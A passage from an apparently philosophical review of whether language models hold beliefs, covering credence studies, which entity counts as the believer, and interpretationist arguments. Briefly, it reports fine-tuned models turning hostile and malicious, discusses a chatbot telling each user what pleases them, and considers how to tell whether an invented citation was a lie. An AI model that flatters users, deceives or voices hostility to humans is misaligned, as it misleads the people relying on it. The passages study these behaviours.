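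Later results are more varied. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting models to take account of evidence. The models updated nearly as Bayes' theorem requires with some methods but not others, and the updates that violated the theorem often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, so reasoning correctly from them made the answers worse. A person who trusts her experience over a bad theory might do well for similar reasons.

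*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models updated inaccurately when they answered without reasoning first, which made them markedly worse at tasks that depended on the updates. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing strategic games moved further from Bayes' theorem as the games went on. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers inferred from the network's internal activity changed more appropriately than the beliefs the models stated. In the biochemical searches, models also overreacted to new results, losing most of their initial beliefs after the first update.

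### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that the researchers tested different models. Pal and colleagues tested seven, several of them small and none released after 2025, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest were versions of GPT-5.6. Smolin and Wilder also found that stronger models did clearly better than weaker ones with the same prompts, so capability evidently matters. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models Pal and colleagues tested, was less consistent than GPT-4o about which answers it defended.

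The tasks differed too. Smolin and Wilder gave a model all the evidence at once and asked for a single decision, whereas Pal and colleagues asked models to revise a probability or bet against a market. A model could be good at the first task and bad at the others. Similarly, people who can say how likely they think it is to rain often can't work out how much a positive medical test should change a diagnosis.

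How the researchers measured belief may matter even more. In the diabetes experiment, the models had to answer T or F, and the researchers calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities of those tokens. This left no room for reasoning, and the models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* also updated poorly without reasoning. Smolin and Wilder let models reason and then estimated each belief from several answers, which reduces the effect of any one odd reply.

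The two papers also set different standards. Suppose a prompt tells a model to screen patients whose risk is at least 20 per cent, but the model screens only those whose risk it puts at 40 per cent or more. If it does this regularly, Smolin and Wilder's formula will fit the higher threshold and predict its decisions well. A test that compares each decision with the correct one will count many of them as mistakes. Both results are right, because the model has a belief that predicts what it does but doesn't use that belief as the prompt told it to.

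Yamin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Wilder worked on both that paper and the later one, and both conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect but useful guides to what strong models will do. Yamin and colleagues also found that a model whose decisions fit its beliefs can still have beliefs that are inconsistent with each other. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model says that smokers have a 30 per cent risk of a disease and non-smokers 10 per cent, it should give the whole group a 20 per cent risk. All the models made substantial errors of this kind, and the ones whose decisions best fitted their probabilities weren't reliably better.

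Smolin and Wilder tested none of the models that Pal and colleagues tested, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods. Running the betting experiment on newer models, with time to reason, would help separate the two. For now, the evidence is strong that the most capable models have beliefs stable enough to explain single decisions, and weaker that they revise those beliefs sensibly over a long task.

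### Whether the tests measure credence at all

Keeling and Street raise the more basic doubt that a model might have credences our methods fail to detect. They think it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and examine three common ways of measuring them.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask the model how confident it is. But a model picks its words partly by chance, so a reply of "75 per cent" is only one of several it might have given. We could ask a hundred times and look at the spread of answers, but the spread depends on the temperature and other settings that the user controls. It would be strange if changing a setting could make a model more confident about who directed a film. They suggest that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, would avoid this distortion, but they say we still lack an explanation of why the spread of answers should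 match the model's credence.

The third method treats the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes" as its credence. But a credence is about a proposition, and a model can affirm the same proposition with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of these words still leaves out hedged answers like "probably". If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence.

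These are good objections to treating any single number as a model's credence. They apply directly to the letters T and F in the diabetes experiment, but less to Smolin and Wilder, who estimated a belief from many differently worded prompts at a temperature of 1. Temperature may also matter less when we infer a belief from choices. If a model had to choose between two tokens, lowering the temperature would make it choose the likelier token more often, but would not move the point at which it was equally likely to choose either. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, αⱼ and βⱼ would grow in proportion, so the threshold would stay the same. This argument doesn't cover models that reason before they choose, because the temperature also affects their reasoning.

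Keeling and Street also assume that credences are real psychological states that cause behaviour. They contrast this with the view, common in economics, that credences are just a way of representing consistent choices, and say that researchers who held that view would look for evidence in choices. Smolin and Wilder provide such evidence, but it doesn't establish that an inner state causes a model's answers. An interpretationist who cares only about behaviour doesn't need to establish this, but Robert Williams, who requires an inner state that plays the belief role, would still need evidence from inside the network.

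### How consistent people are

If perfect consistency were necessary for having beliefs, nobody would have any. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when they described the same option as 400 people dying.

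We don't conclude from this that the participants had no beliefs about the disease, because we can explain their choices by supposing that they understood the numbers but disliked a certain loss more than they liked an equivalent gain. An interpreter who knows this pattern of inconsistency can predict what people will do. Similarly, the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment were more reluctant to act when a decision took the form of a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion.

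Davidson allowed for this kind of irrationality. He thought we can recognise a mistake only if most of what a person says and does makes sense, but he did not give a minimum. The size of an inconsistency therefore seems to matter less than whether allowing for it gives the interpreter a better explanation. If a model's bets bore no relation to its forecasts, its other bets or anything in the prompt, she would have no reason to attribute to it a belief about the outcome. The models that Pal and colleagues tested were more consistent than that, since their bets agreed with each other.

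People also remember some of what they said before, which gives them a reason to keep their beliefs consistent that a model often lacks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models frequently broke basic rules of probability when their answers came from different conversations. For instance, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes might not add up to 1. When the questions came in the same conversation, stronger models mostly kept to the rules. If a person were this consistent within each conversation but contradicted herself from one to the next, we might suspect that she had forgotten what she said, or that we had been talking to two different people.

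## Which thing would be the believer: model, conversation or character

Suppose two people in the same town ask the same chatbot whether closing the high street to cars would be good for its shops. Ana mentions that she runs a shoe shop there, and gets the answer that the shops would probably lose customers. Ben mentions that he cycles to work, and gets the answer that they would probably gain customers. Neither asked for only one side of the argument.

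If one person had given both answers on the same afternoon, we would think that he had contradicted himself, changed his mind or misled somebody, but if they came from two people, we would think only that the two disagreed. An interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make a subject's behaviour coherent, so she needs to know which behaviour belongs to the same subject before she can tell whether there is a contradiction. This is rarely a problem with people, because each of them has one body, one memory and a fairly steady character. A single language model, however, can hold many conversations that share no memory, and can play different characters in them.

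### The candidates

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem. They point out that it arises even for someone who thinks a model's beliefs are only a useful fiction, because she still has to decide whose beliefs to pretend they are. There are several candidates, and they give different verdicts on Ana and Ben:

- The model is the network's design together with its weights. The same model answered both people, so if it is the believer, it seems to have contradictory beliefs about the shops.
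- The hardware is the set of machines that run the model. A company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single server handles many conversations at once. Ana may have talked to several machines, and any machine that also answered Ben would have contradictory beliefs.
- The instance is the model together with the text of one conversation. Ana and Ben talked to different instances, which disagree with each other, but neither contradicts itself.
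- The thread is the conversation with the memory it carries forward, even if the company switches to another model halfway through. Ana and Ben have separate threads, so again there is no contradiction.
- The character is the helpful assistant that the text portrays. If the same assistant talked to both people, it contradicted itself. If each conversation has an assistant of its own, it didn't.

### Conversations and their memory

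Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the things we talk to are threads, virtual entities that depend on the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents, a term that leaves open whether they have real beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he sets five requirements for such a thing. It must process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be coherent in its apparent beliefs and desires, actually have those beliefs and desires, and be a single unified system.

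Chalmers rejects the model as the believer because it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, and because it doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever Ana is talking to learns that she sells shoes. He also thinks a model behaves too differently in different conversations for one description to fit it. In a lecture, he draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, whose characters can't remember their home lives at work or their work at home. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. Phenomenology matters to whether anything is conscious, but an interpretationist can attribute beliefs without settling that question.

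Some chatbots also carry notes from one conversation into the next. If Ana came back a week later and the chatbot remembered her shop, we would naturally treat the new conversation as part of the same thread. She could then fairly complain if the chatbot took Ben's side without explaining why.

When a company switches models during a conversation, the thread continues but the instance changes. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch replaces one mind with another. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers and uses them to process later tokens. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the researchers found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before Claude had started the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would read those words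 but could not use the stored numbers, so it might end the line with "habit" instead.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that nobody persists even through a single conversation, because only the transcript and the similar weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers carry much more than the transcript does. Llama 3 70B, for example, can draw on 64,000 separate connections to the previous 100 tokens when it makes a prediction. But if a different server takes over and runs the same model, it usually recalculates the numbers from the transcript and gets almost exactly the same ones. Beckmann and Butlin think that one mind can survive this. Yet if the transcript and the weights are enough to reconstruct all of these connections, Birch can say that they are still the only things that connect one step to the next.

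An interpreter who cares only about behaviour can mostly ignore this dispute. After a switch of models, she would check whether the new model still uses the information about Ana's shop, maintains the old model's claims and can defend them. If it does, she can explain the whole thread with one set of beliefs.

### Performers and their parts

When chatbots were new, some researchers worried about attributing beliefs to any of these candidates. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that the better models imitate human language, the more likely we are to think they resemble us, and that words such as "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggested a different description in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. As Beckmann and Butlin explain it, the model can play many characters and takes on whichever suits the context.

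If Ana had asked for a speech against the closure and Ben for a speech in favour, role-play would be the obvious description. An actor who plays a prosecutor one night and a defence lawyer the next hasn't contradicted himself. But the actor also has his own opinions, which we could learn by talking to him after the play. A model may not have anything similar, because whenever we talk to it, we get a character. Beckmann and Butlin note that the role-play view can therefore seem to leave no individual, only a model that is very unlike a person and characters that soon disappear.

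Mallory (2023) takes the comparison with fiction further in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, arguing that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but that we give it a meaning in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character. The program ELIZA, for instance, played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought people who became emotionally involved with it were deluded, including his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she used it. Mallory thinks this is unfair to the secretary, who had watched Weizenbaum write the program for months. She could believe it was only a program and still imagine she was talking to DOCTOR.

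We can learn about the real world through make-believe. If you imagine that Italy is a boot and someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch, you find out where Crotone is. Ana might learn about shops from a fictional adviser in the same way. On this account, her conversation and Ben's are separate games of make-believe, so their advisers don't contradict each other, just as characters in different novels don't. But Ana and Ben were both asking about real shops, and they can't both have learned the truth. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments, which suggests that the problem is their reliability. If a thermometer gave shopkeepers and cyclists different readings of the same temperature, we would call it unreliable, but we wouldn't say that it had contradictory beliefs.

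Mallory applies this account only to the chatbots that existed at the time. An interpretationist could also object that a chatbot's character differs from an ordinary fictional one. If we want to know what Sherlock Holmes would have thought about the high street, we can only invent an answer. But we can ask Ana's adviser new questions and see whether its answers fit the beliefs we have attributed to it.

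### Characters that come back

Beckmann and Butlin argue that some of a model's characters are more stable than the role-play view suggests. The numbers that a network uses for each token define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found directions in this space, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits. Pushing a model's internal activity along the direction for malice makes its replies more malicious, and pushing it the opposite way makes them less so.

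Persona vectors help to explain why training a model on flawed code can change how it behaves on other subjects. Researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws, and it began to give violent advice and express hostility to humans when they asked it about other things. In a similar experiment, a model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files said it would like to have Hitler to dinner. The training covered only code, so it can't have taught the model to say this. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the model could already portray a malicious character and that the training made this character its usual one.

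Lu and colleagues asked three models to play 275 roles, including an analyst, a ghost and a librarian, and recorded their internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, although in another it took 19. The most important dimension in all three was how closely the role resembled the usual helpful assistant.

Chalmers often gets emails from people who say they have discovered a conscious being in a chatbot, and he calls this character Aura. Lu and colleagues found that a model moved from the assistant character towards one like Aura when a user kept asking about its experience. When they kept its internal activity close to the assistant's, it stopped behaving like Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and altered the numbers the model had stored while it spoke as Aura. They then asked it ten times who it was. The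 unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one always said it was a language model. This suggests that the character persists partly because the model draws on the numbers it stored for its earlier replies. They tested only one model and describe the result as preliminary.

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable character that a model tends to settle into. They are most confident that the assistant is a persona, but they also see some evidence that the malicious character and Aura are. On one view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds. On another, a mind is everything in the running model that produces a given persona, wherever it appears. On this second view, a man who lost his account and later got the same model to produce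 Aura again would have found the same individual. They don't choose between these views and the view that the mind is the whole instance.

If one assistant talked to both Ana and Ben, it holds contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a single persona can do this. They compare the persona to a tree whose branches have had different experiences, and say this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times. Their answer is reasonable for their own example, in which two users tell Aura incompatible things about recent events. It works less well for the high street example, because Ana and Ben gave the model no evidence about trade. Whether the person asking sells shoes or rides a bicycle doesn't affect how many customers the shops will have.

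Another question is whether a character's beliefs involve more than what it says. Researchers have found a direction in the network's activity that separates claims the model represents as true from claims it represents as false. Beckmann and Butlin report that this direction can depend on the persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a historical figure left a model's representations of truth largely unchanged, whereas training that made it malicious changed them more. So a model that speaks as Charles Darwin may only be playing a part, while training that changes its persona may also change what it treats as true.

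### Choosing the subject that predicts best

In *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use prediction to decide which thing is the subject. As Beckmann and Butlin describe the approach, we should look for subjects whose behaviour fits a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Goldstein and Lederman think a model's instances pass this test but the model as a whole does not.

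They also say that each instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, as its developers intended, and adopts further goals from its instructions. If Ana had asked for a speech against the closure, her instance could have written one without believing it. But she asked a plain question, so if her instance was being honest, it believed what it told her. By the same reasoning, Ben's instance believed the opposite.

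Beckmann and Butlin object that this list of desires doesn't predict Aura, who wants other things and can appear without any instruction from the user. They think an interpreter would do better by also considering the persona. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the persona is a separate believer. Knowing that a friend is drunk helps you predict what he'll do, but you don't have to suppose that someone else has taken his place. The railway worker Phineas Gage became rude and impulsive after an iron rod went through his head, and we still usually say that he was the same person. Similarly, when a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, Aura can still use everything the assistant learned.

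### A new agent each time, or one steady aim

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious objection to attributing beliefs to language models, and they suggest two replies. One is to accept that models are unstable and treat each session as a different agent. On this view, if you ask GPT-4 for poetry one day and play chess against it the next, you are dealing with two agents, and the second wants to beat you at chess and doesn't care about poetry.

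This could make coherence too easy. Suppose the model tells Ana in its third reply that the closure would hurt the shops, and in its fifth that it would help them. An interpreter could remove the contradiction by saying that a new agent had taken over in between. Enough divisions like this would make even a list of random sentences coherent. We therefore need a reason for each division besides the contradiction it removes. We have one for separating Ana's conversation from Ben's, because the instance that talks to Ben has no access to what Ana said. But this reason doesn't apply within a conversation, because the model can read its third reply when it writes its fifth. Also, if an agent lasted for only one reply, the interpreter would have nothing more to predict about it.

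A model's separate sessions are still related to some degree. Yamin and colleagues found that strong models' stated probabilities were useful guides to their decisions in other conversations, which would be hard to explain if the agents in those conversations had nothing in common. So Goldstein and Levinstein's answer is more plausible if we add that a model's instances start with many of the same beliefs.

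Their other suggestion is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that what it says varies because it doesn't always say what it believes. On this view, the model told Ana and Ben what it thought each would like to hear, and its beliefs could be consistent even though its statements contradicted each other. The model itself could then be the believer, which their first suggestion rules out.

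We can use the goal of pleasing users to explain almost anything the model says after the fact. The model told Ana that the closure would hurt her shop, and we might say that it wanted to agree with a worried shopkeeper. If it had told her that the closure would help, we could have said that it wanted to give her good news. An interpreter therefore has to decide in advance what answers to expect if the model has this goal. She could rerun Ana's conversation from the start with Ben's bicycle in place of the shoe shop and everything else the same, to see whether the answer changes. Then she could have both users say that they have no opinion about the closure and will lose money if the forecast is wrong. If the model wants to please them, its answers should now become more alike.

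Even if they did, this would not show that the model had been lying, because a liar has to believe something different from what he says. Suppose the town council used the same model as an agent to plan its budget, and the model always allowed for fewer customers after the closure. The interpreter would then have some reason to think it believed what it told Ana and misled Ben. If nothing it said or did favoured either answer, it would be simpler to suppose that it had no belief about the shops and produced whichever argument suited the conversation.

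Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also finds a single aim behind everything a chatbot says. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a woman who wanted to see where he was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could predict these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By the same standard, he says, it has millions of other beliefs. In another trial, however, it said the wedding was in Paris.

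But he denies that ChatGPT wants to inform or advise anyone. On the intentional stance, desires depend on needs, and he argues that a chatbot has no needs that talking to people could meet. All it wants is to play what he calls the chat game, whose rules require informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. Users can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs but almost no desires.

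A desire to play this game is easier to test than a desire to please, because the rules define what counts as a bad move. If Ana and Ben had asked for speeches for and against the closure, both speeches would be good moves. But they asked a plain question, and the two answers can't both be true, so the model has made at least one bad move. However, Frankish admits that models often break the rule about truth, and if they broke it often enough, there would be little reason to say they were playing this game.

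Frankish's argument that chatbots have only one desire is also less convincing for agents. He says that we attribute more desires to people because what they say is connected with much of their other behaviour. A coding agent's messages are connected with what it does to files and programs, so by the same reasoning it might have more desires, even if it gets most of them from its instructions. Frankish assumes for simplicity that the player is the physical machine, though he allows that each chat might have its own agent. Having an agent for each chat fits his account better, because the machine would be playing many games at once, perhaps including both Ana's and Ben's.

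### One case, several lines of reasoning

An experiment by Smolin and Wilder helps separate what belongs to a model from what belongs to an instance. They took cases from their main study, such as a game of Werewolf, and asked a model to reason about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without yet giving a number. They collected several pieces of reasoning about each case, then continued each one several times by asking for a probability. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each gave 750 answers about 30 cases in every domain.

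They then measured how much of the variation in the answers to a case depended on the reasoning that came before:

share = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

A branch here is one piece of reasoning with all its continuations. The share of variation between branches would be close to 0 if the reasoning made no difference to the answer, and 1 if it completely determined the answer. The share was typically about 0.5, so roughly half of the variation in the answers came from differences in reasoning. It doesn't measure how much the answers varied. If they had all been between 28 and 32 per cent, even a share of 1 would hardly matter.

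Smolin and Wilder also gave the model all 16 of their prompts after each piece of reasoning and, as in their main study, predicted some of the answers from others. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when all the answers came from the same branch, but answers from a different branch usually still had some predictive value. An interpreter who wants to know what a particular instance will do should therefore ask that instance if she can. If she can't, asking another instance of the same model is usually still useful.

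Smolin and Wilder take this to suggest that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. The shared weights may be only part of the reason, because the branches also shared a description of the case. Two different models might largely agree after reading about the same game of Werewolf. To find out how much the weights contribute, researchers could test whether one model's probabilities predict another model's decisions as well as they predict its own.

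The differences between branches don't prove that each branch was a separate believer, either. A juror who could live through the same afternoon five times might reach different verdicts, and we wouldn't conclude that he was five people. But a model's branches can exist at the same time. If one thinks a player is the werewolf and another thinks he isn't, we can't say that the model has changed its mind, because neither belief came first.

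For an interpretationist, then, the instance is usually the best candidate. We can still say that a model believes something if we mean that nearly all its instances do, just as we can say that doctors believe smoking causes cancer. In this sense, a current model believes that Paris is the capital of France. If its answer about the high street depends on who is asking, it has no belief about the high street in this sense, although Ana's instance and Ben's might each have a definite opinion.

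## Whether successful prediction is enough for belief

If we suppose that Ana's instance believes the closure would hurt the shops, we can predict what it will say when she asks about parking or rents. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief when attributing that belief to it explains its behaviour well enough. Their critics usually accept that successful prediction is evidence of belief but deny that it is enough, because something without a mind might in principle behave exactly like something with one.

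Predicting what someone actually does is not enough, as an example from Byrne shows. A man looks at a cup in good light, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe there is a cup there, but he may think it is an illusion set up to fool him, and be playing along so that nobody realises he has seen through it. To rule this out, an interpreter would have to know, as with Byrne's rabbit, what he would have done in other circumstances, for instance if he had thought he was alone. Two well-known thought experiments describe things that seem to have no mind, although we could predict what they would do in any circumstances by attributing beliefs to them.

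### A list of conversations and a body without a brain

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the user types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. An interpreter could explain its replies by attributing beliefs to it, and could correctly predict what it would have said if she had asked something else. But Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because all it does is search a list.

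The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a computer on Mars controlling a living human body that has no brain. The computer stores a huge number of rules, each stating what a typical person with a given history would do in response to a given stimulus. The body therefore behaves as a person would in any circumstances, but Peacocke calls it "just a Martian marionette" and denies that it has beliefs or desires.

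Byrne finds this verdict debatable, and he thinks the Martians and the distance are distractions. He says our opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the body's skull. We already accept something similar with chatbots, whose words appear on a user's laptop while the computation happens in a distant data centre. This distance has no bearing on whether the instance has beliefs. If we ignore the distance, Peacocke's example is a computer that follows a list of stored rules, very much like Block's.

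One reply is that Block's machine could never exist. If a conversation had only 80 words, with ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An hour's conversation is much longer. Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he thought this didn't matter because a theory of what intelligence is should also give the right answer about imaginary cases.

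Another reply is that the beliefs behind the machine's answers belong to its programmers, who had to work out which answers made sense. Davidson said something similar about a machine whose programmer had connected its words with things. This seems right about Block's machine, but an interpretationist who relies on it concedes that whether a system has beliefs depends on its history and not only on how well we can predict it.

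The remaining option is to accept that the machine would have beliefs. Our sense that this is absurd may be unreliable, because we tend to imagine something like a filing cabinet, which could never produce an hour of good conversation, rather than a list too big to fit in the universe.

### Real patterns

Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) is often read as a defence of the view that beliefs are real even though we find them by interpretation. He discusses several pictures made of black and white dots, which a computer produced by adding different amounts of random noise to the same arrangement of bars. You could describe each picture exactly by listing the colour of every dot, but unless there is too much noise, it is quicker to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list,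 whether or not anyone has noticed it.

Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each square on a grid is on or off at the next step. You can arrange the squares to form a computer that plays chess. You could predict its moves by applying the rules to an enormous number of squares, or by asking what a good chess player would do, which is far quicker but sometimes wrong. Someone who only applied the rules could predict every square without noticing that anything was playing chess. He thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind, which let us predict a great deal of behaviour with little effort if we accept some mistakes.

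This is a good answer to the charge that interpreters merely make beliefs up, but it doesn't help much with Block's machine. The machine stores its conversations word for word, but an interpreter could describe them much more briefly by saying what the machine believes and wants. By Dennett's test, then, there is a real pattern in what it says. Dennett would apparently have to accept that the machine has beliefs or dismiss such a machine as impossible.

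Existing language models can't work as Block's machine does. Llama 3 70B, for example, has about 70 billion weights, far too few to store a reply to every conversation it might have. It may have memorised some nursery rhymes and famous speeches, but it has to compute most of its answers.

Changing an entry in Block's list would affect only the conversations that used that entry. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which researchers made a similar change to a language model. They adjusted one of its middle layers so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as a person with this false belief would. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, although such a person might. The model had something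 more general than an entry in a list, but less general than an ordinary belief.

### Whether its training explains as much

Developers train a language model to continue text, and some people think this explains its output without any mention of beliefs. Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks both Bob and BOT, a simple chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Shanahan thinks only Bob literally knew the answer, although Alice might say that both did. The model inside BOT predicts which words are likely to come next. Shanahan says that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, you can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that you know that twinkle, twinkle, little.

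Shanahan adds that the model does the same thing when it completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong walking on the Moon as when it completes one about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire, although we know that only the first is about the real world. Unlike BOT, Bob can also look at a map or ask someone else, and he understands that his answer will affect what Alice believes. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but he thinks one as simple as BOT has none. He doesn't object to casual remarks such as "my phone thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes them seriously.

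An interpretationist can accept this account of how the model works and still attribute a belief to it because of how its answers fit together. If it answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it should also answer that the drive from Burundi to Rwanda goes north. Reciting "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" doesn't constrain its other answers in this way. Current chatbots also treat fact and fiction differently. If you ask one for directions to the Shire, it will normally reply that the place is fictional.

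Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and never meant that chatbots can't have beliefs because they are just text predictors. In his view, the word applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then change what they do. You can check whether a pot is full of water by going to look, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks we can use the word with less caution as systems gain the ability to take in images, fetch web pages, run programs or control robots. By this standard, it is more appropriate to attribute beliefs to the coding agent that reran a failing test and withdrew its suggestion than to BOT.

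The training explanation is also less useful for prediction by itself than it seems. If all you know is that a model continues text plausibly, you still have to work out which continuation would be plausible, probably by imagining a well-informed, helpful writer and asking what she would believe and want to say. A sceptic can answer that these beliefs belong to the people whose writing the model imitates. That answer is reasonable when the subject is Burundi, but less convincing for the midnight bug, which nobody who wrote the training data knew about.

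Chalmers accepts that explaining a model's behaviour by its algorithm will often predict that behaviour better than explaining it by beliefs. He still thinks belief explanations are worth having, because people can understand them, they give the system's reasons, and they capture generalisations that algorithmic explanations miss. But predicting behaviour doesn't always require attributing beliefs, even to people. You can predict that a colleague will arrive at nine just from knowing that she always does. Goldstein and Levinstein note that philosophers also debate whether we need to attribute beliefs and desires to animals to predict what they do.

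### An invented reference

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot for research on car-free streets. It recommends a paper by two economists and gives the title, journal and year, but no such paper exists. In a similar example from Shanahan, someone tells a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of". He regards this as a natural way to talk that helps us make sense of the rest of the conversation.

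We can test whether the chatbot believed the paper existed by going back to the point in the conversation before it recommended the paper and asking again. If it had the belief, it should usually recommend the same paper, and it should name the same authors if we ask who has studied the subject. If it was only producing text that looked like a reference, the names and titles should vary. Asking a follow-up question instead wouldn't test this, because the chatbot could repeat the authors' names from its earlier reply whether or not it had believed in the paper when it first mentioned it.

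If the chatbot invents a different paper every time, the design stance lets us predict its answers better, and we should stop attributing the belief to it. We might still attribute a more general belief. If all the invented papers report that sales went up, the chatbot may believe that research has found this, without believing that any particular paper exists. But if it always recommends the same nonexistent paper, it is more natural to say that it has a false belief, perhaps learned from a website in its training data that made the same mistake.

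Chalmers similarly thinks that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, whereas one whose answer depends on how you ask has no stable belief on the subject. He compares the second case to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", when a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to believe it.

The chatbot might also have been lying. To show this, we would need evidence that it believed the paper did not exist. For example, we could give it a search tool and ask it to summarise its sources. If it looked up all the real papers but never searched for the invented one, we would have some reason to think it knew that paper was invented.

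### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers offers a way to discuss such cases without first settling what belief is. According to his quasi-interpretivism, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. The interpretation has to make sense of the system's behaviour and help to predict it in a wide range of cases. Quasi-desires work in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself like this, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

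The thought experiments about Block's machine and Peacocke's body are therefore no objection to quasi-interpretivism. Both would have quasi-beliefs, and we could still argue about whether they had beliefs. The term "quasi-belief" is also useful in practice. A programmer who knows that a model quasi-believes it is writing a program for Linux rather than Windows can predict which commands it will use, whatever she thinks about machine minds.

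Congdon objects that even ELIZA might count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and he thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model's beliefs are real. Chalmers can answer the first point, because a quasi-desire has to predict behaviour in many situations. ELIZA would respond to a serious answer and to nonsense in much the same way, so attributing curiosity to it would soon lead to bad predictions. The second point is harder to answer, but Chalmers only meant to postpone the question of whether the beliefs are real.

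Another complaint is that the label "quasi-belief" hides how a model's behaviour differs from ours. Some effects of belief may be as strong in a model as in a person and others missing, but the label may lead people to expect all of them in a weaker form. The edited model sent visitors to Rome but couldn't name Rome's new tower. A chatbot may recommend a paper it has never come across in any form, whereas a person has usually at least heard of a paper they recommend. On this view, it would be better to record which effects of belief are present in each situation and expect surprises in new ones.

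In reply to a related objection, Chalmers says that a model's behaviour needs only a core of consistency for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to it, and that where its behaviour is too inconsistent, it has none. This deals with known inconsistency, but it doesn't tell us how far we can rely on an attribution in untested situations, which is what worries the critics. The term "quasi-belief" can also mislead if people use "only a quasi-belief" to mean that a model has no real beliefs, which Chalmers's definition doesn't imply.

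### Whether interpretationism attributes too much

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to systems that don't have them. You can explain a robot vacuum's movements by saying it wants to find dust, but in his view that doesn't describe what is really happening. He thinks words such as "believe" and "know" refer to states of minds and brains. When we apply them to a language model, which works very differently, we imply that it has the same kind of state.

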